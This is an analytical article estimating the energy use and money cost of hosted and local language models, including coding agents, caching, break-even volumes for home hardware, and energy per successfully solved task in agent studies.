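The reasoning replies were 11 times as long and each token used about twice the energy, so a response used 23 times as much energy. The average ratio across all the language models was 25, about double the 13-fold increase that Oviedo and colleagues calculated, even though their long and short replies differed more in length.

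These readings cover only the chips. In Google's data, the whole service used 1.72 times as much energy as the chips, at a PUE of 1.09. At a less efficient data centre with a PUE of 1.45, the factor would be about 2.3, so doubling the chip reading is a sensible rough correction. For Qwen 3 32B, doubling gives about 0.05 Wh per chat response and 1.2 Wh with reasoning.

Even when doubled, the 32-billion-parameter model's energy use in ordinary chat was only about 0.3 joules per token. Qwen2.5 7B, less than a quarter of its size, used 2.48 joules per token on the home graphics card that Zähl and colleagues tested, not counting the rest of the computer. A provider using batches smaller than 512 would lose some of this advantage, but would lose all of it only if its server were handling very few requests at once.

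### From open-weight models to closed ones

Nobody outside the companies can run GPT, Claude or Gemini on a metered chip. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, launched CLEER, a method that estimates these models' energy use by using open-weight models as stand-ins. The group measured more than 20 open-weight models under realistic serving conditions, in over 2,400 test runs. It matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it when a customer uses them, then estimates the closed model's energy use from their measured power curves. For Gemini, the group starts from Google's disclosure, because Google runs the model on its own chips, which outsiders can't meter.

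By these estimates, the same task can take more than 30 times as much energy with one model as with another, and the companies' most capable models use nearly four times as much on average as their lighter ones. A lower price doesn't reliably mean lower energy use, since in about one comparison in five the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy.

The method assumes that a closed model that performs like an open one also uses a similar amount of energy. But a provider can make the same model faster by running smaller batches, which raises its energy per token, or by using newer chips, which usually lowers it. Chung and colleagues found that at equal speed the B200 used a median of 35% less energy than the H100, ranging from 82% less to 53% more. So the estimates are probably better for identifying large differences, such as the fourfold one, than for ranking similar models.

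The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses a default PUE of 1.45, the average for US data centres, which alone makes its figures a third higher than they would be with Google's 1.09. It also assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so it doesn't count the extra energy used by a model that writes twice as much as the others.

### Coding agents

The energy used by a median chat prompt is a very poor guide to the energy used by an agent, because one instruction can set off many model calls with long inputs. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, checked the logs of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. In eight weeks to July 2026 he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to over 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He used 2.9 million tokens per prompt, compared with about a thousand for a simple chat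 exchange. His central estimate is that this work used 170 kWh, whereas Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt would give less than 0.3 kWh.

Simple versions of the formula in the previous section fail here because they attribute all the energy to the output. Based on benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues collected, a server running Llama 3.1 405B uses 1.3 Wh to answer a 500-token input with a 2,000-token reply, and about 13 Wh when the input is 20,000 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues say their estimates are too low for very long inputs and leave out the extra work of managing an agent.

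Caching avoids most of this work, so an estimate for an agent needs separate energy rates for new input, cached input and output. Anthropic doesn't publish them. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), a software developer's analysis of his own logs, derives them in three steps.

1. He took Epoch AI's estimate that a GPT-4o query with 100,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens uses 40 Wh.
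2. He assumed that an output token uses five times as much energy as an input token, because Anthropic charges five times as much for it. Solving for the two rates gave 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 per million output tokens.
3. He used Anthropic's prices again for the cache. Reading a cached token costs a tenth of the input price, so he set it at 39 Wh per million, and writing a token to the cache costs a quarter more than ordinary input, which gave 490.

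His median session had 24 requests and 592,000 tokens and came to 41 Wh. On a median working day, with two or three agents running at a time, he used about 1,300 Wh.

All four rates depend on the query chosen in the first step. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 Wh for 10,000 input tokens would halve every rate and lower the session's total to about 21 Wh. Couch's median session averaged about 25,000 tokens per request, so the longer query he chose seems to overestimate its energy use, as he intended. Relying on prices is a bigger weakness. Couch calls it "pretty silly" in a footnote because prices reflect business strategy and the true ratio between input and output energy changes with the length of the conversation.

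He also checked his result against an estimate of Anthropic's power use. His usage came to about 75 Wh per dollar, which at roughly $10 billion of annual revenue would mean about 85 megawatts for serving customers. Epoch AI researcher Josh You put the real figure at more than 80 megawatts. This suggests his estimate isn't wildly wrong, but 80 megawatts is only a lower bound, and the many customers who pay by subscription may get more tokens per dollar.

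Hausfather applied three sets of rates to his own token counts: Couch's, those of Watershed, a carbon accounting company, and those of claude-carbon, a tool that infers energy from prices. The three estimates fell between roughly 70 and 330 kWh. They are not fully independent, because Couch's rates and claude-carbon's both rely on prices and count a cached token as about a tenth of a new one.

His estimate depends most on how he counted cached tokens, because 96% of his tokens were cache reads and only 0.4% were output. Using Watershed's rates, he calculated totals with a cached token at 1%, 10% and 25% of the energy of a new input token. Each total is about 60 kWh for everything else, plus about 11 kWh for each percentage point assigned to cached tokens.

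| Energy of a cached token, relative to new input | Cache reads (kWh) | Total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | about 70 |
| 10% | about 110 | about 170 |
| 25% | about 270 | about 330 |
| 100%, as if there were no cache | about 1,080 | about 1,140 |

The last row extends his pattern and shows the result of multiplying the log's total by a single rate, the same mistake that caused a 17-fold overcount on a local machine.

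Nobody outside the companies knows which of the first three rows is closest. On a local machine with one user, cached tokens seem to use very little energy by themselves, since Li and colleagues' energy equation has no term for them and still matched the measured total. On a shared server, however, the cache takes up memory that could have held other conversations, which makes batches smaller and increases the energy used per output token. The size of the increase depends on where the provider keeps the cache and how busy the server is. The 10% figure is based on price rather than measured energy use.

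Couch's median session used 41 Wh and Hausfather's about 600, but their estimates per token are within about 15% of each other. Hausfather's median session used more energy because it had around ten million tokens, 17 times as many as Couch's. Some of Hausfather's sessions had several agents analysing large datasets. The Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session on the same model, and a heavy agent session more than 100 times as much. Because the amount of work varies so much, Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, suggests replacing energy per prompt with energy per completed task.

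Anyone repeating the exercise can find the token counts in Claude Code's local files, but has to remove duplicates first. Claude Code writes the same totals on several lines for each response, and Hausfather found that adding up every line overcounts by a factor of about 2.2. His files were also stored twice, and the analysis code, which Claude wrote, counted both copies until Hausfather noticed that the numbers looked too high.

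## Working out the cost in money

Customers of a hosted model know its price exactly because the provider bills them, but they can only estimate its electricity use. The owner of a local model can measure its electricity use with a meter but gets no bill for the machine's wear, idle hours or upkeep, so many comparisons count the local model as free.

### How providers charge

Providers usually charge per million tokens, with separate rates for new input, cached input and output. OpenAI gives this formula for a request:

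charge = new input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate

The table shows standard autumn 2026 rates in dollars per million tokens. The rates come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for the open-weight Gemma model, OpenRouter.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
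| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 26B, 15 providers | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.05, where offered | 0.15 to 0.60 |

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate to cache text for five minutes and twice the rate to cache it for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input rate on most of its models. A five-minute cache saves money after one reuse, because writing the text and reading it once costs 1.35 times the input rate, while sending it twice without caching costs twice the rate. An hour-long cache saves money after two reuses.

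Caching saves the most money on agent runs. The 80-minute agent run from the section on home energy measurement sent 13.95 million input tokens, but the server had to process only 478,000 of them. It wrote 102,000 output tokens. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, the run would cost about $29 without caching and $3.60 with it, if the provider's cache worked as well as the local one.

Customers pay less if they can wait. Both companies halve their rates for batch jobs, and OpenAI takes 30% off some models if the customer agrees to wait up to two hours for an answer, or 40% for up to eight hours. The fastest version of GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times afterwards. Both companies also add 10% for keeping the processing in a chosen region, and charge $10 per thousand web searches on top of the tokens.

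Rates per token are hard to compare across models because each model family splits text differently. Anthropic warned in its notes for Claude Sonnet 5 that the same text would produce about 30% more tokens than on Sonnet 4.6. The developer Simon Willison called this effectively a 30% price increase, but Anthropic had also cut the input rate from $3 to $2, so the same text cost about 13% less. In the home-automation study, Kasnesis and colleagues sent identical device-control prompts to two hosted models, and the prompts came to 28,122 tokens on Sonnet 5 and 20,921 on Haiku 4.5. Because Sonnet 5's input rate is also twice Haiku's, it costs 2.7 times as much to read the same prompts. The simplest way to check is to send a few typical documents to each model and compare the token counts in the replies.

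A subscription replaces these rates with a monthly fee and a usage limit, so the price per token depends on how much the customer uses. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* describes heavy users of Anthropic's $200-a-month plan who used about 835 million tokens a month, worth $2,000 to $3,000 at the company's token rates. Subscriptions to open-weight models at $80 to $100 a month handled the same load, which would have cost $400 to $1,600 at token rates. A subscriber who sends a few questions a week may pay more per token than the list price. Usage limits also change. Anthropic extended a temporary 50% increase in its coding tool's weekly allowance at least four times in the summer of 2026, and warned that capacity might be tight.

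### Why a price is not a cost

On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its smallest model, by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The cost of running the model almost certainly did not fall that much in a day. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, while OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* stresses the company's efficiency gains. Both explanations may be right, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

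Less than two weeks later, Anthropic cancelled a plan to raise Sonnet 5's rates by half. According to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*, the company didn't explain the decision. A provider can sell below cost to win customers, or charge far more than cost when it has no close rival, so a low price is weak evidence that a model uses little electricity or hardware.

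Open-weight models give a clearer view of costs because many companies sell the same model. OpenRouter lists 15 providers of Gemma 4 26B, the best all-round local model in the home-automation study. The cheapest charges 4 cents per million input tokens and 15 cents per million output tokens, and is the slowest, at 34 tokens a second. The fastest generates 172 tokens a second and charges 9 and 28 cents. The most expensive charges 15 and 60 cents but generates only 45 tokens a second and has the lowest uptime, at 94%. A low price can also be a sign of heavier quantization.

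The cheapest provider gets only 9% of the model's tokens, so customers aren't choosing on price alone. Weighting each provider's effective price by its share of the traffic gives an average of about 7 cents for input and 27 cents for output. Doubleword's price page, *google/gemma-4-26B-A4B-it*, lists cached input at a quarter of the normal rate, while many providers on OpenRouter charge about half.

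Today's price is still the right number for someone deciding what to buy now, since it is what they will pay, but it is a poor guide to what they will pay in three years. Anthropic's official rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), notes that promotional prices do not change its list prices, so customers can pay more when a promotion ends even if the list price stays the same.

### What owning a machine costs

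The owner of a local machine pays most of its cost whether or not the model does any work. Spread over the machine's life, the fixed cost per day is

F = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ days of use + idle power × 24 hours × electricity price + upkeep and labour

In February 2026, NVIDIA raised the price of its DGX Spark, the desktop machine in the home-automation study, from $3,999 to $4,699, citing a worldwide memory shortage (NVIDIA, 2026, *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*). In October it released a version with 64 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, starting at $4,999 (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*). That is $300 more than the 128 GB version cost after the February increase. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, describes the 64 GB version as NVIDIA's attempt to offer a more affordable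 option.

The memory shortage affects every computer that can hold a large model. In February, memory made up about 35% of HP's cost of making a PC, roughly twice its share in the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Gorgon Halo pushes on-device AI memory to 192GB*. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary is one of the largest memory makers, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Hosted providers will also pay more. Nvidia has told its biggest customers to expect server prices to rise by more than 15% from early 2027, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026). But a provider spreads the cost of its servers over many more tokens than a home user does, so the same percentage increase adds much less to the cost of each request.

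Shopping around can still save money. In October, Dell sold a workstation with the same chip for $1,000 less than Nvidia's (Clark, 2026, *Nvidia’s DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup*). An AMD-based mini PC with 128 GB cost $2,700 in February (Saha, 2026, *Nvidia GB10-powered DGX Spark with 128 GB LPDDR5X memory*), though its price has probably risen since.

For the calculations below, the machine is the 64 GB DGX Spark at $4,999. Gemma 4 26B takes up roughly 15 GB at 4 bits, so it fits easily. Assume that the machine lasts three years and then has no resale value, and that it draws 40 watts at the wall when idle and 100 watts when busy. Kasnesis and colleagues did not measure power, so these wattages are rough guesses from other tests of the same chip. At the average US household price of 18.44 cents per kilowatt-hour, the fixed cost is

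F = $4,999 ÷ 1,095 + 0.04 kW × 24 h × $0.1844 = $4.57 + $0.18 = $4.74 a day

The purchase price makes up 96% of this daily cost, so the assumed lifetime affects the total far more than the wattage does. A five-year life would lower the total to about $2.92 a day, and a resale value of $1,500 after three years would lower it to $3.37.

The calculation leaves out labour, which people often forget. Someone has to install the serving software, update it and diagnose failures. One hour a month at $40 adds about $1.30 a day, more than a quarter of the machine's own cost. Someone who already owns a suitable computer for other reasons can leave out the purchase price and count only electricity and their own time.

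### The break-even volume

Suppose a user makes n requests a day. A hosted model costs n × p, where p is the price per request. A local model costs F + n × e, where e is the electricity each request adds above idle power. The two costs are equal when n × p = F + n × e, which gives the break-even volume

n* = F ÷ (p − e)

Above n* requests a day, owning the machine is cheaper. The formula assumes that both models do the work equally well.

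The result is meaningful only if the machine can handle n* requests in a day and p is larger than e. The second condition can fail for small models on ordinary hardware. On the mid-range graphics card that Zähl and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 7B used 2.48 joules per output token, or 0.69 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. The electricity for a million tokens costs about 17 cents after adding a third for the rest of the computer. The cheapest provider on OpenRouter charges 15 cents for a million output tokens from Gemma 4 26B, a much larger model. At those rates, a user with short prompts and long answers would never break even, even if the computer were free.

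### The home-automation bill, reworked

Kasnesis and colleagues ran 280 test calls through each model. The calls cost $12.13 on Claude Sonnet 5, $3.06 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0 on each local model. Nvidia's academic grant programme supported the study with two DGX Sparks, so $0 may be close to what the researchers paid, but a buyer would have to pay for the machine.

The study must have priced input to the hosted Sonnet 5 at $3 per million tokens rather than $2. Its 116 device-control calls to the model averaged 28,122 input tokens each, or 3.26 million in total. At $3 per million, this input costs $9.79, nearly all of the $9.86 that the study reports for those calls. At $2 it would cost $6.52, and the remaining $3.34 would have to cover about 2,900 output tokens per call, which is impossible in replies that took 3.2 seconds.

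Anthropic never charged that rate. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) lists $2 for input and $10 for output from launch, and a note from 10 August makes those rates permanent in place of the planned $3 and $15. Kasnesis and colleagues describe their figures as measured spending, but their software most likely multiplied the token counts by the planned rates. At the actual rates, Sonnet 5's bill falls by a third, to $8.09. Haiku's bill is consistent with its list price of $1 for input and $5 for output.

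Neither bill seems to include a caching discount, although 81% of the money went on one long prompt that hardly changes from call to call. The user's request comes before the long device list, which keeps the list from being cached and also slowed the local models in the speed tests. Moving the request to the end would let the cache cover almost all of the prompt.

The study used two buildings, so the reordered prompt would need two cache writes, one per building, and the other 114 calls would read from the cache. For Sonnet 5, the device-control calls would then cost

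- two writes: 56,244 tokens × $2.50 per million = $0.14
- 114 reads: 3.21 million tokens × $0.20 per million = $0.64
- output: about $0.05

The total is $0.83 instead of $6.57, which lowers the whole bill from $8.09 to $2.34. The same change lowers Haiku's bill to $0.92. The planning prompts also place the request before the device list, and reordering them could cut Sonnet 5's bill by up to another $0.80. Nobody has tested whether the models perform as well with the new order.

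The table gives the break-even volumes at F = $4.74. Gemma4 26B averaged 5.8 seconds per call on the local machine, so the electricity above idle costs about 0.002 cents per call, which makes almost no difference to the break-even volumes. Kasnesis and colleagues do not report Gemma's token counts, so the estimates for hosted Gemma and GPT-6 Luna use Haiku's counts of about 2.84 million input tokens and 44,000 output tokens, without caching.

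| Hosted alternative | Bill for 280 calls | Cents per call | Break-even, calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, as the study reports | $12.13 | 4.33 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, at the actual price | $8.09 | 2.89 | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the device list cached | $2.34 | 0.84 | 570 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, as the study reports | $3.06 | 1.09 | 430 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with the device list cached | $0.92 | 0.33 | 1,400 |
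| GPT-6 Luna | $0.31 | 0.11 | 4,400 |
| Gemma 4 26B, fastest provider | $0.27 | 0.10 | 5,000 |
| Gemma 4 26B, cheapest provider | $0.12 | 0.04 | 12,000 |

Correcting the price and adding the cache raises the break-even volume against Sonnet 5 about fivefold. To break even against the same Gemma model on a provider's servers, the owner would need about 5,000 calls a day, which would keep the machine busy for eight hours. At 5.8 seconds a call, the machine can handle at most about 14,900 calls a day. Caching the device list would raise that limit, but it would also lower the hosted price.

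Few homes come close to these volumes. In a separate test on a working installation, 46 requests to an all-hosted system cost $2.47, or 5.4 cents each. If that bill also used the planned rates, each request actually cost about 3.6 cents, and the machine would pay for itself at around 130 requests a day even without caching. A large office might make that many requests, but a family probably wouldn't.

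The cache discount depends on how often people use the system. At 570 calls a day in the study's mix, a device command arrives about every four minutes over a 16-hour day, so a five-minute cache would often still hold the list. A household that gives ten commands a day would nearly always pay the full input rate plus the surcharge for writing to the cache, so it would spend less with caching off. But ten commands a day cost only around 60 cents, far below the daily cost of the machine.

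A cheaper machine changes the result more than any other adjustment. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* gives a price of $1,300 to $1,800 for a used computer that can run a 27-billion-parameter model. At $1,500, with an assumed idle power of 60 watts, the fixed cost is about $1.64 a day, which cuts every break-even volume in the table to roughly a third. The owner would then break even at about 200 calls a day against Sonnet 5 with caching, and 1,800 against hosted Gemma. Kasnesis and colleagues did not test such a computer, so its speed on the long device prompt is unknown. Their bill suggests that a home-automation system with this traffic should run on a computer that somebody already owns or use a cheap hosted model.

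### Studies that assume a busy machine

The best-known analysis of this question reaches a much more favourable result for local models. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compared nine open-weight models with commercial services such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. They calculate the number of months until the hardware pays for itself:

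months = hardware price ÷ (monthly bill for the same tokens from a provider − monthly electricity)

One study found break-even times of 0.3 to 3 months for small models on a $2,000 RTX 5090 graphics card, 2 to 34 months for medium models, and 4 to 69 months for the largest models, which need servers costing up to $240,000.

Qwen3-30B, for example, generates 180 tokens a second on the card, or 114 million in a month of eight-hour working days. Pan and colleagues assume that the provider would have billed a third of those tokens as input and two thirds as output. At GPT-5's rates of $1.25 and $10 per million tokens, the bill would be about $808 a month. Electricity costs $15 a month, so the card pays for itself in 2.5 months.

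The result depends on the card being busy for the whole working day. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, which is less than a tenth of the card's capacity. A company using 10 million tokens would save only about $70 a month, and the card would take 29 months to pay for itself.

The assumed mix of tokens also favours local models. Agents read far more than they write, and the heavy agent users described earlier sent about nine input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, 10 million tokens a month would cost $21 at GPT-5's rates, and the card would take about eight years to pay for itself.

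Pan and colleagues do not compare a local model with the same kind of model hosted by a provider. At the fastest provider's rates for Gemma 4 26B, a similar mixture-of-experts model, the full 114 million tokens would cost about $25 a month. Subtracting $15 for electricity leaves a saving of $10 a month, so the card would take more than 17 years to pay for itself. Serving several people at once would shorten this. The home machine with two RTX 5090s generated 1,128 tokens a second across eight streams. At that rate for eight hours every working day, two $2,000 cards would pay for themselves in about 32 months.

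The analysis also leaves out the cost of staff, idle power and the computer around the card. Pan and colleagues leave staffing and maintenance to later research, along with checking their estimates against real installations. Their formula is sound, and readers can reuse it with their own organisation's actual token use.

### What owners report

The owner of that two-card machine reports that on an average day it processes 224 million input tokens, 182 million of them from the cache, and writes 2.25 million output tokens, all in 3.8 hours of active work. The owner estimates the electricity at about $11 a month, based on 500 watts during those hours. That seems to leave out idle power. If the machine draws 100 watts for the other 20 hours a day, the bill doubles to about $22.

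The owner estimates that the hardware, which cost $6,000 to $8,000, will take 25 to 33 years to pay for itself, because it saves only about $20 a month compared with a $200-a-month subscription. Pricing the same tokens at per-token rates gives very different results.

| What the machine replaces | Hosted price of a day's tokens | Time to recover $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $146 | 7 weeks |
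| Gemma 4 26B, fastest provider | $13 | 18 months |
| Gemma 4 26B, cheapest provider | $3.80 | 6 years |
| A subscription, by the owner's estimate | not by the token | 25 to 33 years |

These rows use the caching rates in the providers' price lists and $22 a month for electricity. The GPT-6.2 Sol row overstates how well the local machine compares on cost, because GPT-6.2 Sol is a stronger model and would probably finish the same work with fewer tokens. The Gemma rows may understate it, because the machine runs Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model that needs more computation per token than Gemma and would probably cost more to buy from a provider.

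The owner found the same spread for a much larger system, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips running the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Compared with paying per-token rates, it would pay for itself in 1.15 years with no caching and in under three months if 92% of the input came from the cache. Compared with 29 subscriptions, it would take 22 to 27 years. Caching shortens the payback time, probably because a local server gets through far more tokens a day when most of them are already in its cache, and a provider would bill for each of those tokens, though at a reduced rate.

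Hegghammer, at the other extreme, now rarely uses his £1,500 of graphics cards. Spread over two years, they cost about £2 a day, not counting electricity. That would pay for about ten tasks a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the hosted open-weight model he prefers, which costs about 26 cents per task by the figure he cites. More memory would cost him several thousand pounds, and he estimates that a home system able to run the largest open-weight models would cost £30,000 to £40,000.

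## Counting the cost of a solved task

The break-even volumes for the home-automation system assume that the local and the hosted model do the work equally well. If one fails more often, its failed runs add to the cost, so a model that is cheap per run can be expensive per solved task. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's finance leadership makes the same argument about money. The arithmetic is sound, although OpenAI has an interest in the argument because it sells expensive, reliable models.

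### The formula

Suppose each run solves the task with probability p, and someone repeats the task until a run succeeds. On average this takes 1/p runs. One of them is the success, so the other 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p, are failures. The expected cost is therefore

cost per solved task = cost of a passing run + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failing run

Li and colleagues derive this for energy, but it works for anything that adds up across runs, including money, time and output tokens. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gave an earlier version for money, dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate, which gives the same result.

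If every run takes 10 minutes and half succeed, each success comes with one failure, so a solved task takes 20 minutes on average. At a success rate of 5%, each success comes with 19 failures, and a solved task takes 200 minutes. Failing runs can also take more time and energy than successful ones, because a stuck agent often keeps going until something stops it. If each failing run takes 20 minutes instead of 10, the totals rise to 30 and 390 minutes. In the 14 setups where Li and colleagues had energy readings for both outcomes, a failing run used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as a passing one.

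When passing and failing runs cost the same, doubling the success rate lowers the cost per solved task as much as halving the cost of every run, whatever the success rate. The formula therefore doesn't support the claim by Li and colleagues that, at a success rate of 5%, raising that rate matters about ten times as much as speeding up the device. The success rate matters more in practice because it varies more. In their study, one change of settings raised it 25-fold, and few hardware upgrades make a run 25 times cheaper.

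### Engineering agents in two simulators

Li and colleagues tested agents on two kinds of engineering work. In MATLAB/Simulink, which simulates systems drawn as block diagrams, the agents repaired, tuned, extended and built models of power converters, circuits that change the form or voltage of electricity. In PSCAD, a power-grid simulator, they ran 13 studies, such as locating a fault on a long power line.

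The converter work produced 2,041 valid runs, 617 of which passed, and the grid studies added 39 attempts. Most local runs used Flash-Next on a single DGX Spark. The hosted model was GPT-6.1 Sol, and some tests also used two earlier hosted models.

| Task | Success rate of Flash-Next |
|---|---|
| Carrying out one step of an existing design | 75% |
| Repairing a faulty converter model | 73% |
| Tuning a controller, with one submission | 8% |
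| Tuning a controller, seeing the simulated result of each proposal | 54% |
| Adding a function to a working model | 7% |
| Building a model from a specification, up to 115,000 output tokens | 2% |
| Building a model from a specification, up to 230,000 output tokens | 49% |
| Grid studies | 81% (21 of 26) |

Flash-Next mostly succeeded when it started from something that already existed and mostly failed when it had to produce a design. The hosted models passed 84% to 100% of runs in most kinds of converter task they attempted, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 13 grid studies. The hosted models did worse on single-submission tuning (53%) and repairs (67%). The repair rate is lower than Flash-Next's, but it comes only from an earlier hosted model.

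Each percentage averages over easy and hard cases. Flash-Next repaired 83% of the small models, which have a few hundred blocks or fewer, but only 57% of those with about 3,000. The energy per solved repair rose from 46 to 192 kilojoules, so the average of 96 would be too low a budget for someone whose models are all large.

The repair runs also show that energy per run can be misleading. gpt-oss-120b had the lowest median energy per run in the comparison, at 8.6 kilojoules, but it passed only 8 of 111 runs, so it used 215 kilojoules per solved repair. Flash-Next used about 70 kilojoules per run and 96 per solved repair, though the two models may not have received the same mix of easy and hard cases. The formula needs the average energy per run rather than the median. A minority of long runs raised gpt-oss-120b's average to about 15 kilojoules, so dividing its median by its success rate would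 give only 119 kilojoules per solved repair.

This has little effect on the electricity bill, since 215 kilojoules costs about a cent. Failed attempts matter because they use up time as well as energy.

### The output limit

Li and colleagues first limited each run to 115,000 output tokens, and Flash-Next built a working converter model in 1 of 48 runs. In 26 of the 48, it used up its tokens before writing anything to the file and submitted the empty template. With the limit at 230,000 and reasoning switched on, it passed 32 of 62 runs. The table gives the cost of each solved building task.

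| Model and output limit | Passes | Time per solved task | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Next, 115,000 | 1 of 48 | about 70 hours | 5.4 million |
| Flash-Next, 230,000 | 32 of 62 | 5.2 hours | 400,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 115,000 | 12 of 12 | 23 minutes | 29,000 |

Doubling the token limit more than doubled the energy each failure used, from 167 kilojoules to about 400 for a run that used every token. But failures per success fell from 47 to about one, so the time and tokens per solved task fell about 13-fold.

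The 70-hour figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. The usual 95% interval for 1 success in 48 runs is 0.4% to 11%, which puts the time per solved task between about 13 and 400 hours. For 32 successes in 62 runs, the same calculation gives 4 to 7 hours. Both ranges are too narrow, because many of the runs repeat the same few tasks.

The hosted model used no more than half of the smaller limit in any run. With reasoning at its lowest level, it again passed 12 of 12, taking 3 to 9 minutes each. One of these runs used 440,000 input tokens, 92% of them cached, and 6,200 output tokens, which would cost about 17 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's rates. By the earlier calculation, a 64 GB DGX Spark costs about $4.74 a day, so 5.2 hours on it cost about a dollar, even if the machine is never idle. Flash-Next needs the 128 GB version, which probably costs more.

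As with the run times, the gap reflects differences in both the model and the machine. The agent program may also have favoured the hosted model, because Li and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, for both models, and it may suit other companies' models less well.

Flash-Next had no information about how much of its limit remained. When Li and colleagues added the remaining amount to every tool result, the share of runs that hit the limit fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. The share of successful runs went from 14 of 24 to 12 of 16, and the energy per solved task fell by about 40%. In four of the runs without this information, the agent had already saved a working model but kept going until it hit the limit. The two batches ran at different times, so the size of the energy saving is less certain.

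### Feedback, effort and clearer instructions

Letting the agent see simulation results helped even more. On one tuning task, Flash-Next passed 3 of 160 runs when it could submit settings only once. When it saw the simulated result after each proposal and changed one quantity at a time, it passed 15 of 16. On a second task, feedback raised passes from 1 of 32 runs to 31 of 32. Feedback helped much less when no setting could meet the specification and the right answer was to say so. The agent still proposed settings in most of those runs, and an extra confirmation round corrected only 2 of 16.

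More computing effort had mixed results. On the building tasks, the agent made five times as many tool calls with reasoning off and used five times as much energy per solved task. On one tuning task, however, eight runs with reasoning on spent 4.4 hours reasoning and succeeded three times, while a success with reasoning off took about two minutes. Putting the tool manual into the model's input produced no successes in 16 runs, perhaps because the manual took up space on every turn. The samples were small, and none of the differences between levels of reasoning effort was statistically significant.

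Greater speed alone didn't reduce energy use either. Two linked DGX Sparks running a larger model generated text nearly twice as fast as one, but the pair used 15% more energy on the repairs that both setups solved every time.

The instructions also affect the success rate. In one software-repair task from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent at low reasoning effort solved the problem 47% of the time from the raw bug report. High effort raised this to 99%, and rewriting the report as a structured specification did about as well. By the formula, a 47% success rate means more than one failed run for every success, so retries may use up the money saved by lowering the effort.

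### Cheap models that cost more

Two other studies from 2026 measure energy per success on ordinary machines. Panigrahy and colleagues ran 11,621 small jobs on three kinds of computer. On one of these, the GB10, they compared TinyLlama 1B with two larger models on seven kinds of question, answered either in one call or by an agent. In 6 of the 14 comparisons, TinyLlama used the least energy per attempt, but Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, used the least per correct answer. Five of those six results held even when they assumed that TinyLlama had been unlucky and Qwen3 lucky.

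They also compared a single model call with an agent that plans, uses tools and retries. On tasks where the single call often succeeded, the agent used 1.8 to 51 times as much energy per correct answer. The agent used less energy per correct answer only on an exact calculation, which it passed to a calculator. Mistral 7B got that calculation right in 3 of 30 single calls.

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, ask how long a task has to be before a larger model uses less energy. If every step must be right and a model gets each one right with probability r, a task of L steps succeeds with probability r to the power L. A model with r = 0.95 finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one with r = 0.99 finishes it 82% of the time. If the less reliable model uses a tenth of the energy per step, its advantage per solved task shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold. The two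 models use the same energy per solved task when

L = ln(ratio of energy per step) ÷ ln(ratio of reliability per step)

which here gives about 56 steps. They tried this with 15 open-weight models on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. One test had the model keep the running total of an order. At 20 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model used 0.39 kilojoules per solved task and a 27-billion one used 4.2. At 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used 39 kilojoules and an 8-billion one 10.4. In a harder test that required correct tool calls, the 27-billion-parameter model used the least energy from about 50 to 60 steps. The formula's crossover fell within the measured range in 72 of 88 cases, but Siraj and Barbati fitted and tested it on the same runs, with only 15 per model and task.

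Splitting a long task into parts that can be checked separately helps unreliable models a lot. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 60-step task 4.6% of the time, so it takes about 1,300 steps per success. If the task is split into six parts of 10 steps, and each part is retried until it passes its check, a success takes about 100 steps, not counting the checks.

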